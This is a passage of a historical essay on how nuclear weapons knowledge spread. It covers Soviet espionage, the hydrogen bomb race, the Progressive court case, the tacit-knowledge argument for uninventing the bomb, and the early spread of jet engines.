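The most ambitious argument that the time mattered concerns the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, but he agreed to one in 1950. The North attacked that June, ten months after the Soviet test. If spying saved more than ten months, then without it Stalin would have had to decide before he had a bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the war might then have come later or not at all. Its argument doesn't depend entirely on spying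 having saved time. Even if Gordin is right, a programme without stolen plans would have run a greater risk of bad luck and a long delay.

Some direct evidence supports the link. According to Haynes, when Stalin sent his message approving the attack, he gave three reasons for changing his mind: the Communist victory in China, a speech in which the American secretary of state left South Korea out of the area the United States would defend, and the Soviet bomb, which made Truman unlikely to answer with atomic weapons.

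But the first two reasons would have held without the third. The Soviet Union also had little usable nuclear arsenal in 1950. Burr notes that it had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Stalin didn't act as though the bomb protected him, either. He kept the test secret, and Holloway concludes, in a passage that Carnegie Quarterly quotes, that Stalin did not believe it had made his country secure. Haynes himself calls the bomb a contributing factor in the war, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

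Haynes also thinks it mattered that Stalin got the bomb rather than one of his successors. Stalin died in March 1953, so espionage made that difference only if it saved at least 42 months. Even the latest of Holloway's dates implies a slightly smaller saving.

How much the United States lost depends on what it would have done with a longer monopoly. It had nine bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) observed that the West had shown little inclination to use its advantage for risky expansion, let alone a preventive war. But the end of the monopoly did change American policy. In April 1950, partly in response to the Soviet test, Truman's officials drew up NSC 68, a report calling for a massive increase in military spending.

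## What rivals learn from seeing a weapon work

The most important fact about the American atomic bomb was that it worked, and from 6 August 1945 the Soviet Union could learn this from newspapers, without spies. Knowledge gained from seeing someone else succeed is a *proof of possibility*. After the war, many scientists said that the main secret had been that an atomic bomb was possible, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed it.

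Soviet intelligence had been collecting reports on the American bomb project for almost four years, but Beria feared they might be planted. The destruction of Hiroshima was evidence that nobody could fake. Stalin set up the Soviet crash programme two weeks later.

A rival's successful test can change a government's decision to start a weapons programme, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bomb is worth 30 to a government, a programme costs 10, and its physicists put the chance of success at one in five. The expected return is 6, which is less than the cost, so a cautious government doesn't start. Once a rival's bomb explodes, the only remaining doubt is whether the government's own people can build one too. If their chance is three in four, the expected return rises to 22.5, which is more than the cost.

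Seeing a rival succeed also affects how long a team keeps trying. Suppose four approaches look plausible, each takes a year to test, and only one works. Testing them in random order, a team would take two and a half years on average to find it. A team that doesn't know whether any of them works may test only two before giving up, which leaves an even chance of missing the right one. A team that has seen a rival succeed will carry on. If it can also tell that two of the four could not have produced what it saw, its average falls to a year and a half. Hiroshima ruled out very little in this way, and the Smyth Report did much more to narrow the Soviet choices. The hydrogen bomb is harder to judge, because the design the Soviet Union had stolen was wrong.

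### The wrong secret

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy than fission alone. From 1942 the physicist Edward Teller pursued a design known as the Super. Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on it at Los Alamos in April 1946, left two months later, and passed on what he had learned.

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950. Within months Stanislaw Ulam, working first with Cornelius Everett and then with Enrico Fermi, had calculated that the existing design, known as the Super, was very unlikely to work. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history written in 1952 by Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theory at Los Alamos. Bethe wrote that the work of 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong. He added in a covering letter that if the Russians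 had relied on the spy Klaus Fuchs, Americans could only be happy about the Russians' wasted effort. Teller and Ulam found a different principle early in 1951, and the United States tested it in the Mike explosion on 1 November 1952.

The Russian evidence mostly supports Bethe. *The Race Accelerates*, by Goncharov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, draws largely on the Russian Presidential Archive. Soviet physicists decided to abandon the Tube, their version of the Super, only in December 1953, about three years after the American calculations. They had a second design, Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake", so the Tube never took up the whole programme. The stolen reports also helped somewhat by getting Soviet leaders interested in the weapon and giving the physicists more ideas.

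Teller disagreed with Bethe at the time. He feared that Fuchs had also given away an idea that later became part of the successful American design, and he was right. Fuchs's documents reached Moscow in 1948, but Soviet physicists thought they had a simpler way to do the same job, so they kept his version as a backup and never analysed it. They had part of the answer for about six years without recognising it. According to Holloway, nobody in the United States saw the idea's significance before about March 1951 either.

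Probably the most useful thing a spy could have reported in 1951 was that calculations had shown the Super would not work. The United States could keep that failure secret much more easily than a success, because a calculation produces no explosion for a rival to observe.

### The fallout argument

If Fuchs didn't supply the working principle, the United States may have revealed it by testing in the open air, as Hirsch and Mathews suggest. The Mike test scattered radioactive debris around the world, and chemists who studied American samples discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium. The proportions of such products depend on conditions inside the explosion, so a good team could in principle work back from them to how the bomb worked.

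Bethe found this convincing. He told Hirsch and Mathews in interviews that Sakharov could very easily have drawn the right conclusion, and that the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of November 1955 were about the time needed to study the debris and build a bomb. He knew the methods well because he had chaired the American committee that analysed debris from the Soviet test of August 1953. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, had tried to get Mike postponed. In 1954 he testified that the debris of the first Soviet bomb had given the United States considerable evidence about its type and how it was made, and he was sure that Mike would be similarly useful to the Russians.

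The Soviet Union could therefore have learned the principle from fallout. Bethe said he couldn't prove that it had, and Hirsch and Mathews concede that they don't know. A Russian physics journal translated their article in 1991 in the hope that Soviet designers would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov did so in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), after the authorities had lifted some restrictions. Documents from the time are better evidence than anyone's later opinion, and they suggest that the Soviet Union did not learn the principle from fallout.

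*On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, a top-secret report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), is the most telling source. It describes the first comprehensive Soviet collection of fallout, which took place between March and June 1954, well over a year after the Mike test. Soviet scientists had caught traces of Mike only in March 1953, with about 0.5 microcuries of radioactivity, and a thorough isotopic analysis needed about 50. A cruder test to identify the type of bomb needed less, so the shortage alone doesn't quite settle what they could have learned from Mike's fallout.

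But the designers' actions suggest that they had not learned the principle from Mike. In November 1953, Goncharov writes, the government ordered a more powerful version of the layer cake. In January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich sketched a new kind of bomb, but nothing in their memo indicates that they understood the step that would make it work. They and their colleagues found that step in March and April 1954.

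Soviet aircraft were by then collecting debris from a new series of American tests, flying 390,000 kilometres in all over the Soviet Union and China, but the debris does not seem to have led the designers to the new principle. In February 1955, ten months after the designers had found it, Kurchatov and colleagues still had not detected it in the American debris, and they concluded that three of the American bombs were similar to the Soviet layer-cake bomb of August 1953. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that Soviet scientists remained unsure whether the Americans used the same principle even after developing their own version. It also points out that the security services would have had every reason to credit espionage for the hydrogen bomb, since that would have discredited Sakharov, who had become a dissident.

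Independent discovery is therefore much better supported than the fallout theory. The Russian weapons establishment has a reputation to protect and controlled which documents were released, but it seems unlikely to have invented a secret report in which its own analysts misjudged the American bombs.

### What the explosions did reveal

The American programme influenced the Soviet one in simpler ways. Soviet leaders put off a decision on the hydrogen bomb until Truman announced his, then committed themselves less than four weeks later, on 26 February 1950. Truman's announcement was enough to end the delay, even though it revealed only that the United States would try to build the weapon. Nobody yet knew how to build one, so the announcement did not show that it was possible.

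Mike proved that a very large hydrogen explosion was possible, but it seems to have encouraged the Soviet Union to keep working on the wrong design. A month after the test, Beria wrote to Kurchatov that the layer cake, the Soviet design, was of paramount importance, and that the Americans appeared to have tested devices "of this type". He knew the Americans had succeeded, but he wrongly assumed they had used the same approach as his own people.

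By contrast, the Bravo test of 1 March 1954 pointed Soviet physicists towards a design that worked. They had just given up the Tube, and they had growing evidence that the layer cake could not be made much more powerful. According to Goncharov, Bravo made it clear that an effective method existed and that it could be neither of these. That left a family of designs based on an idea that Sakharov had suggested in 1949 and that another physicist, Viktor Davidenko, had been urging on the theorists since 1952. The theorists had shown little enthusiasm because they expected enormous difficulties. After Bravo they knew that the idea had to work, and they found out how within weeks.

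In 1952, an American success was compatible with every design on the Soviet list. By March 1954, the Soviets' own failures had left only one design that could explain such a success. Proof that a weapon is possible is most useful to a rival who has already done much of the work and can therefore tell what the success rules out.

Goncharov's story of those weeks rests partly on memory. He says the work moved too fast for anyone to write papers showing who had thought of what, and the only document he cites on the question dates from August 1954. The physicist Lev Feoktistov recalled rumours that the idea came from Zeldovich, from Sakharov or from both. Goncharov also calls the decision to drop the Tube, which came before Bravo, the pivotal event. The designers might well have reached the answer without the American test, though some months later.

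The Soviet Union took about as long as the United States to get from the idea to a test. Teller and Ulam wrote up their idea on 9 March 1951, and the United States tested it about 20 months later. The Soviet Union had the idea in the spring of 1954 and tested its bomb on 22 November 1955, also about 20 months later, so it was three years behind at both points. Goncharov writes that once the Soviet designers knew what to build, they had everything they needed, because the layer cake had already given them the materials and the methods of calculation.

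In the terms of the simple model, learning was on the critical path for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, whereas uranium and plutonium had set the pace of the first Soviet bomb. Ignorance of a single idea seems to account for almost the whole lag. Keeping that idea secret delayed the Soviet Union by up to three years, even though it already had fission bombs and some of the best physicists in the world. Three years is an upper limit because Soviet physicists might have needed much of that time even with a hint, as their treatment of Fuchs's documents suggests.

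### Five roads to the hydrogen bomb

By the end of 1968, five countries had tested a full hydrogen bomb, meaning a design whose power can be increased almost without limit. This definition excludes the Soviet "layer cake" bomb of August 1953, although it was twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and Soviet leaders called it a hydrogen bomb.

| Country | First fission test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Years between them | Years after Mike |
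|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

These intervals depend on which test is counted. Counting the layer cake would cut the Soviet interval to four years. According to an account of the British programme in the London Review of Books, written while the government still kept the power of the 1957 tests secret, the first real British hydrogen bomb exploded in April 1958. Later histories give November 1957. Mike was an experimental apparatus that weighed about 80 tons, while the Soviet bomb of 1955 was dropped from an aircraft. The United States did not drop a hydrogen bomb from the air until 1956, so by that measure it was behind the Soviet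 Union.

The intervals in the fourth column depend on more than whether a country already knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. Three of the four followers were faster than the United States, which had no one to follow, but France took longer, even though it had known since before its first fission test that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The intervals also depend on when each country began to take the hydrogen bomb seriously. Soviet theorists started in 1946, three years before their country had any bomb at all, and the American programme had low priority until 1950.

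The intervals are even less useful for deciding who discovered the principle independently. China's 32 months could be the result of excellent physics or of a leak. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he could not explain China's speed. He thought the French had been slow partly because they collected fallout on the ground, where it is less informative. But fallout is unlikely to explain why China was the fastest of the five, because the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, the year before China's first bomb. Chinese scientists may still have kept older samples.

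Britain is the best case for the fallout theory, but even there the evidence conflicts. Bethe said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the idea from debris from the Soviet test of 1955. The United States had supplied the debris because it wanted a second opinion. The physicist John Ward joined the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston early in 1955, where his job was to uncover the secret of Teller and Ulam's invention. On his first day he found a design for the Super waiting for him, but it didn't help. He later said that he had worked out the principle himself within six months, which would be before the Soviet test.

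Both stories could be partly true. Ward didn't get on with William Penney, the director, who showed little interest in his idea, and Ward soon went back to America. Soviet debris might then have persuaded Aldermaston that Ward's proposal, which it already had, was right. This is a guess, but it fits the dates.

Better evidence of British independence comes from a meeting in Albuquerque in the autumn of 1957, where British scientists presented their designs to Americans who were under orders to reveal nothing. The Americans were polite about the bombs Britain had already tested. When they saw an untested British hydrogen bomb based on the Teller–Ulam principle, they noticed at once that it differed from their own version. Someone working from a stolen blueprint would have had little reason to change the design. Wellerstein and Geist make a similar point about the Soviet bomb, which appears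 to have grown out of the layer cake rather than an American design.

### *The Progressive* and a secret confirmed in court

By 1979 an amateur could learn a surprising amount about hydrogen bombs. That year Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how they work. Wilson (2021) says in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, one of them by Teller. Morland said that all his sources were unclassified. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design wherever it comes from.

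To win, the government had to show that the article was dangerous, which meant showing that it was substantially right. Bethe stated in an affidavit that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and that he did not believe scientists outside government programmes knew the concepts in it. A foreign weapons designer reading Morland's article would otherwise have had to wonder whether a journalist had got it right, but now had sworn confirmation from one of the most eminent physicists in the field that he largely had.

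The court sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The judge, Warren (1979), accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country move faster by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example of a blind alley, he cited French physicists who, in the late 1930s, left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, an error nobody noticed for about a year.

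Warren also rejected the claim that everything in the article was already public, because he found concepts in it that he could not find elsewhere. He stressed the skill it had taken to ask the right questions and tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Morland had also talked to people who knew the answer, and an attentive interviewer can infer even from a refusal to discuss something that he is getting close. Although Morland did not work from published facts alone, the case shows that they had narrowed the possibilities enough for a persistent outsider to guess most of the rest.

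The government eventually dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979. It probably had little practical effect. The next country to claim a hydrogen bomb was India, in 1998, after decades of running a nuclear weapons programme.

In 1999 a congressional committee investigating Chinese espionage published a drawing of an American warhead, and a former weapons designer denounced it as a gross breach of security. According to Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999), the drawing had already appeared in a news magazine and seemed to contain little more than Morland's article had twenty years before, including at least one of his mistakes.

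## Tacit knowledge and the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb was about ideas, which spread easily on paper. Building a bomb also takes skill, and part of that skill is tacit. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the concept of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but nobody could write instructions that would let a child learn without falling.

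Polanyi's reasons for stressing this were partly political. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared state control of science. On this view, if research depends on knowledge that exists only in researchers, the state cannot take possession of it, and scientists should manage themselves. The concept also fits how laboratories work. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, yet physicists elsewhere often couldn't build one without help from one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimenters of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

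In the 1990s two sociologists turned the concept into an argument about disarmament. Most people assume that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, any more than fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that in an "important (though qualified) sense" it could happen. Their argument runs like this:

1. Designing and making a nuclear weapon depends partly on judgement that nobody has written down.
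2. People learn this judgement by working beside those who already have it, and they keep it accurate by testing weapons.
3. If designing and testing stop for long enough (they suggest two generations), the people with the judgement retire and die without successors.
4. Anyone who wants the weapon after that has to create the judgement again, and there is no reason in principle why this should be easier than creating it the first time.

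Even if all the blueprints survived, the ability to use them would still be gone. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint, but they had to learn it through practice and can't be certain they work the way the original toolmakers did.

### What the designers could not write down

The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected the design work to be easy. The Independent recounts that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory for that reason, since Wigner thought the hard part was producing the plutonium. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, wrote that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn's plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff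 numbered about 3,000.

Tacit skill accounts for only part of that growth. The laboratory also took on purifying plutonium, and a discovery in physics, the plutonium-240 problem, forced it to switch to implosion. But much of the remaining work was closer to a craft. No earlier use of high explosives had demanded such precision, and the staff had to learn how to mould them without cracks or bubbles. Over 18 months they used more than 20,000 castings in trial implosions and rejected many more. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They think the records suggest otherwise, though the historians who compiled those records weren't asking this question.

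Their more direct evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By the late 1980s designers had simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines of code and some of the fastest computers in the world, but they still didn't trust a calculation by itself. One said that the programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Tests almost never matched the predictions exactly, and designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the bomb's energy came within 25 per cent of it. They then adjusted the program to fit the test results. Sometimes nobody knew why a program gave the right answer.

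The designers filled the gap with judgement, by which they meant a feel for which parts of a calculation to believe and how a weapon would respond to cold, ageing or manufacturing quirks. One of them tried to write it all down in a secret textbook but found he couldn't, because the subject was too "dynamic". A newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become a real designer. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it had about seventy.

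The factories needed this judgement too. Parts arrived with nicks and scratches, and discarding or fully testing each one cost too much. For each type of weapon, Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 requests a month to decide whether a flaw mattered.

The weapons designers had a reason to overstate the importance of their judgement. Governments were discussing a permanent ban on nuclear tests, and a ban looks more dangerous if designers can't do their job without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of staff who wanted a ban also thought judgement was important, and that the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, didn't claim the programs were enough.

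A more serious weakness is that most of the interviewees had spent their careers on compact modern warheads, which have little margin for error. A bulky first bomb has far more. Their accounts of how difficult their work was may therefore be weak evidence of what a new nuclear state needs to know.

The best evidence that judgement decays without tests comes from the American moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Some senior people left, and those who stayed, especially the younger ones, increasingly trusted their calculations. After the moratorium, a single underground test of how weapons age showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of radioactive decay in tritium, a form of hydrogen that many warheads use to strengthen the fission explosion. The result cast doubt on a large part of the arsenal. The laboratories still knew how to make a bomb, but they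 had become too confident about how well their bombs would last.

### Livermore's failed tests

Livermore opened in September 1952, and its early record looks like an ideal test of the tacit-knowledge thesis. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, and it could use the American stock of fissile material, so it didn't need to build reactors or find uranium. But apart from Teller, few of its people had ever designed a weapon.

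Livermore fired its first device, Ruth, from a 300-foot steel tower in Nevada on 31 March 1953. *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (Physics and History, 2020) puts the yield at about 80 tons of TNT; the designers had expected 1,000. A bomb normally vaporises its tower, but more than half of this one was left standing. The second test failed eleven days later. In 1954 the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb produced 100 kilotons instead of the expected megaton, according to a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory had its first successful test in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

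Dennis takes the episode as evidence that capable people with all the documents can still fail to make a weapon. That is true, but inexperience may not be the main reason Livermore failed. Livermore had set out to be a "new ideas" laboratory and chose not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two devices used a compound of uranium and hydrogen in place of metal. Tom Ramos, who wrote the *Physics and History* account after reading some three dozen documents from the time, says a major problem was the lack of data on how such compounds behave under pressure. The same lack of data had perplexed Richard Feynman at Los Alamos during the war. Such data is explicit knowledge, but nobody had it, so Livermore couldn't find it in the Los Alamos files.

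Experience might still have helped, since a veteran might have distrusted a prediction based on so little data. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had opposed the second laboratory and took its failures as proof that it lacked the expertise to design weapons.

But the foreign record suggests that inexperience alone doesn't explain Livermore's failures. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that up to the time they wrote, every other country's first test seems to have worked. Those countries had less access to American knowledge than Livermore did, and most had none of its people. They wanted a bomb that would certainly explode and spent years making sure of it, while Livermore tried something new after six months.

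### Britain, Pakistan and the others

Britain had the best start of any country that followed the United States. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. When the implosion work there became too abstract, Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on the motion of fluids, supplied the physical intuition the Americans were missing. After Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, the British veterans compiled a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating the work. Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered the details well from reporting them to Moscow and, unlike his colleagues, had taken papers home.

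The copy took five years, longer than the original. The veterans could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but nobody knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. They had felt sure of the explosive lenses but found no way to stop them shrinking unevenly in the mould, and ended up filling the gaps with adhesive tape. Under a 1944 plan, a research establishment of fewer than 400 people would have handled both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

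Britain's bomb wasn't a copy, either. William Penney, who led the project, changed the core in 1950 because he thought the original design was unsafe to carry in an aircraft, and the team changed it again in 1951. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952.

Part of the trouble was that the skill at Los Alamos was spread across thousands of people, and twenty people could take away only the parts they had worked on. But not all of the five years were spent recovering skill. Other British departments were slow to release trained staff, the country had less to spend on fissile material, and plutonium supply was still a problem in the final year. The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show that the same difficulty affects every national programme.

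| Country | Start of the bomb project | First test | Years | Papers from an earlier design | People from an earlier design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes, from spies | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes, partly from memory | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Scraps | No |

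Experienced people were not the key to speed. Britain had them, but it was slower than the Soviet Union, which had only the papers, and no faster than France, which had neither the papers nor people experienced in weapon design. French scientists had worked for the Manhattan Project, but only on fissile material. The Chinese got a little help from two Soviet weapons designers, who said so little that the Chinese remembered them as mute monks, but who left behind shredded but legible notes when Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960.

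The comparison can't settle much, because Stalin spared no expense while Britain limited its spending. The later programmes also had more published material to draw on. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken, since all these countries had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon. They base their case instead on the practical problems of building one. Every programme whose history they could trace had the same stubborn problems with casting explosives or metal, timing the detonation, or the small device that starts the chain reaction, and had to solve them for itself.

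Pakistan's case comes closest to separating the effect of skill from that of material. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a detailed design for a bomb that China had exploded in 1966. According to news reports that Dennis cites, the gift, made in 1982, also included enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. If so, Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion despite having a proven design and the means to build it. One American official remarked that having a cookbook doesn't mean the first cake will come out right. The evidence is all second-hand, and Pakistan may have been in no hurry to use uranium that it couldn't yet replace. But it is a better case for the thesis than Livermore, because the Pakistanis were trying to copy a design that worked.

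### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 Livermore began an experiment that seems to weaken the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could do the same. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published the documents the government has released about it.

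The rules show how seriously Livermore took unspoken knowledge. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow might reveal that they were on the wrong track. To learn the result of a test, they described the test on paper, and unseen bomb designers sent back the answer.

They chose plutonium implosion over a uranium gun, partly because it was a more interesting problem, although they said they could have finished a gun design much sooner. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, later told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that access to plutonium and uranium, not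 scientific know-how, limited the spread of the bomb.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that censors removed every passage that would show whether the design was sound. In the uncensored text, two Livermore reviewers report that their calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The reviewers had programs calibrated against real explosions, which the young physicists did not. Frank's remark was published decades later, from Dobson's memory, and "order of magnitude" could mean anything from a very large explosion to a rather small one. Wellerstein guesses that the design would have yielded a few kilotons, if anything.

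Even if the design would have worked, the experiment tested only what three people can do on paper. They never had to cast an explosive lens or melt plutonium, the jobs that had held up Britain. They also had unusual talent and help. Frank told an audience that he didn't think just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. The supervisors' replies replaced experiments that a real country would have had to carry out.

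The experiment does show that by the mid-1960s the explicit side of designing a first bomb had become a modest task for good physicists. Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Oppenheimer's estimate of about six theorists, which was badly wrong in 1942, had become roughly right. The physicists thought their fission bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

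### Skill that moves into machines

Tacit knowledge does not have to stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers then built the skill into a machine. Laboratories now buy the machine and train people to use it, which requires much less learning than the first technicians needed.

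Bomb-making has changed in a similar way. By 1995 anyone could buy relevant software and computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had in the early 1970s. Vacuum furnaces and high-speed cameras were also on sale, though buying them might attract attention. If skill moves into equipment faster than people forget it, a future bomb-maker would have less to reinvent than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies.

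MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to test this objection. From the mid-1970s Iraq spent heavily on a bomb and bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies. When inspectors dismantled the programme after the Gulf War of 1991, they found at least five designs, none of them ready to build. An American weapons designer who studied them thought each one primitive but better than the last. The fissile core Iraq was considering was so close to critical that one inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame the programme's lack of progress on a shortage of skilled people.

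That is probably right about the designs, but Iraq did not have enough enriched uranium for a bomb. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to calutrons, the slow electromagnetic separators that Lawrence had built for the Manhattan Project. Even a team of Los Alamos veterans would have had to wait for the uranium.

Iran's trouble with its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, is an example of missing know-how. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how the machines kept going out of balance and disintegrating, and the engineers couldn't see why. The technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more, a trace of sweat was enough to wreck a centrifuge. The Iranians had plenty of documents on centrifuges but nobody to tell them to wear gloves. Still, they lost only some machines and, Carrigan thinks, probably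 weeks of work. Once they had found the answer, anyone could write it down in a sentence. A good deal of what looks like tacit knowledge may simply be things that nobody has bothered to mention.

Countries can also acquire weapons skills without hiring bomb designers. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states hardly ever recruited foreigners for important work, and instead sent their own people abroad to train, often in civilian laboratories, and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, which it later dismantled. Staff at civilian reactors learn to handle fissile material and to predict how neutrons behave in it. Work in mining and on anti-tank weapons preserves some of the skill needed to shape explosions. If every weapons designer retired tomorrow, these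 industries would still train people in much of what a new programme needs.

### How far uninvention could go

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept most of these limits. They agree that nobody will forget that the bomb is possible, and that neighbouring industries preserve related skills. They also can't rule out a cruder route to a bomb. Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, argued in the 1970s that someone with stolen fissile material could make a rough but workable bomb with ordinary tools, though as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried. He later co-authored an analysis that put much more emphasis on the range of experts required.

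So they never claimed that forgetting would be enough. Uninventing the bomb would also require controlling fissile material and persuading governments that they were safer without the weapon. Lost skill would add delay, which might give inspectors time to notice a new programme before it succeeded. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, develops this into a broader account of "unmaking" a weapons complex, which combines the erosion of tacit knowledge with dismantling institutions and changing what nuclear weapons mean to people.

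The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, which made it possible to check part of the argument. At the time, designers at Los Alamos worried that their successors would approve weapons on very little data. The laboratories turned to simulation and to experiments without a nuclear explosion, and later planned to certify weapons that way. They proved more durable than MacKenzie and Spinardi had expected, though disagreements about what counts as good evidence became sharper. A laboratory can pass on a good deal of judgement without explosive tests if it keeps recruiting and reviewing its members' work, and if its staff still believe in its purpose. They will also develop new judgement about simulations. It is hard to know without a test whether that judgement is any good for designing an unfamiliar warhead. Because the work never stopped, the period since 1992 is not the two-generation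 break that uninvention requires.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Nearly every state that tried hard for long enough has succeeded, though it is easy to decide afterwards that a country which gave up hadn't been trying hard. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya, or at least promised it, the equipment and plans for an entire weapons programme, but Dennis doubts that anybody in Libya could have used them. Among countries with trained engineers, however, it is hard to find one that had the fissile material and failed for lack of skill. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", meaning that a programme without it fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer.

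Nobody has a good estimate of how much learning these skills delays a country's first weapon. The Iranian mistake wasted weeks and the Pakistani bomb took years, but neither figure measures that delay, because a country can learn to cast explosives while it is still building its reactors. Only the skills that require plutonium to practise, such as making the British crucibles, have to wait until the country has some.

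## Manufacturing skill: the slow spread of jet engines

A country that wants to make jet engines can buy one, take it apart and measure every piece, which no bomb programme could do with a bomb. Jet engines need no uranium, and textbooks explain how they work. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor before rushing out of the back. Yet China has worked on modern fighter engines since the 1980s, and its engines still wear out much sooner than American ones. Jet engines are therefore a good case for studying how long the need for manufacturing skill can delay the spread of a technology.

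The idea of the jet engine was unlikely to stay in one country. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930, and the Air Ministry saw so little value in it that it did not keep the patent secret. Whittle (1945) recalled that his company, Power Jets, ordered an experimental engine in June 1936. It ran in April 1937. In the same year Hans von Ohain, a young physicist working for the German aircraft maker Heinkel, ran a demonstration engine on hydrogen. A later version powered the first jet flight in August 1939, almost two years before a Whittle engine flew. Because Whittle's patent was public, this case is not a clean test of secrecy. Still, classifying the patent would probably have gained Britain very little, since von Ohain said he had started from his own idea and engineers in several countries had already written about gas turbines for aircraft.

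### Buying the Nene and copying the B-29

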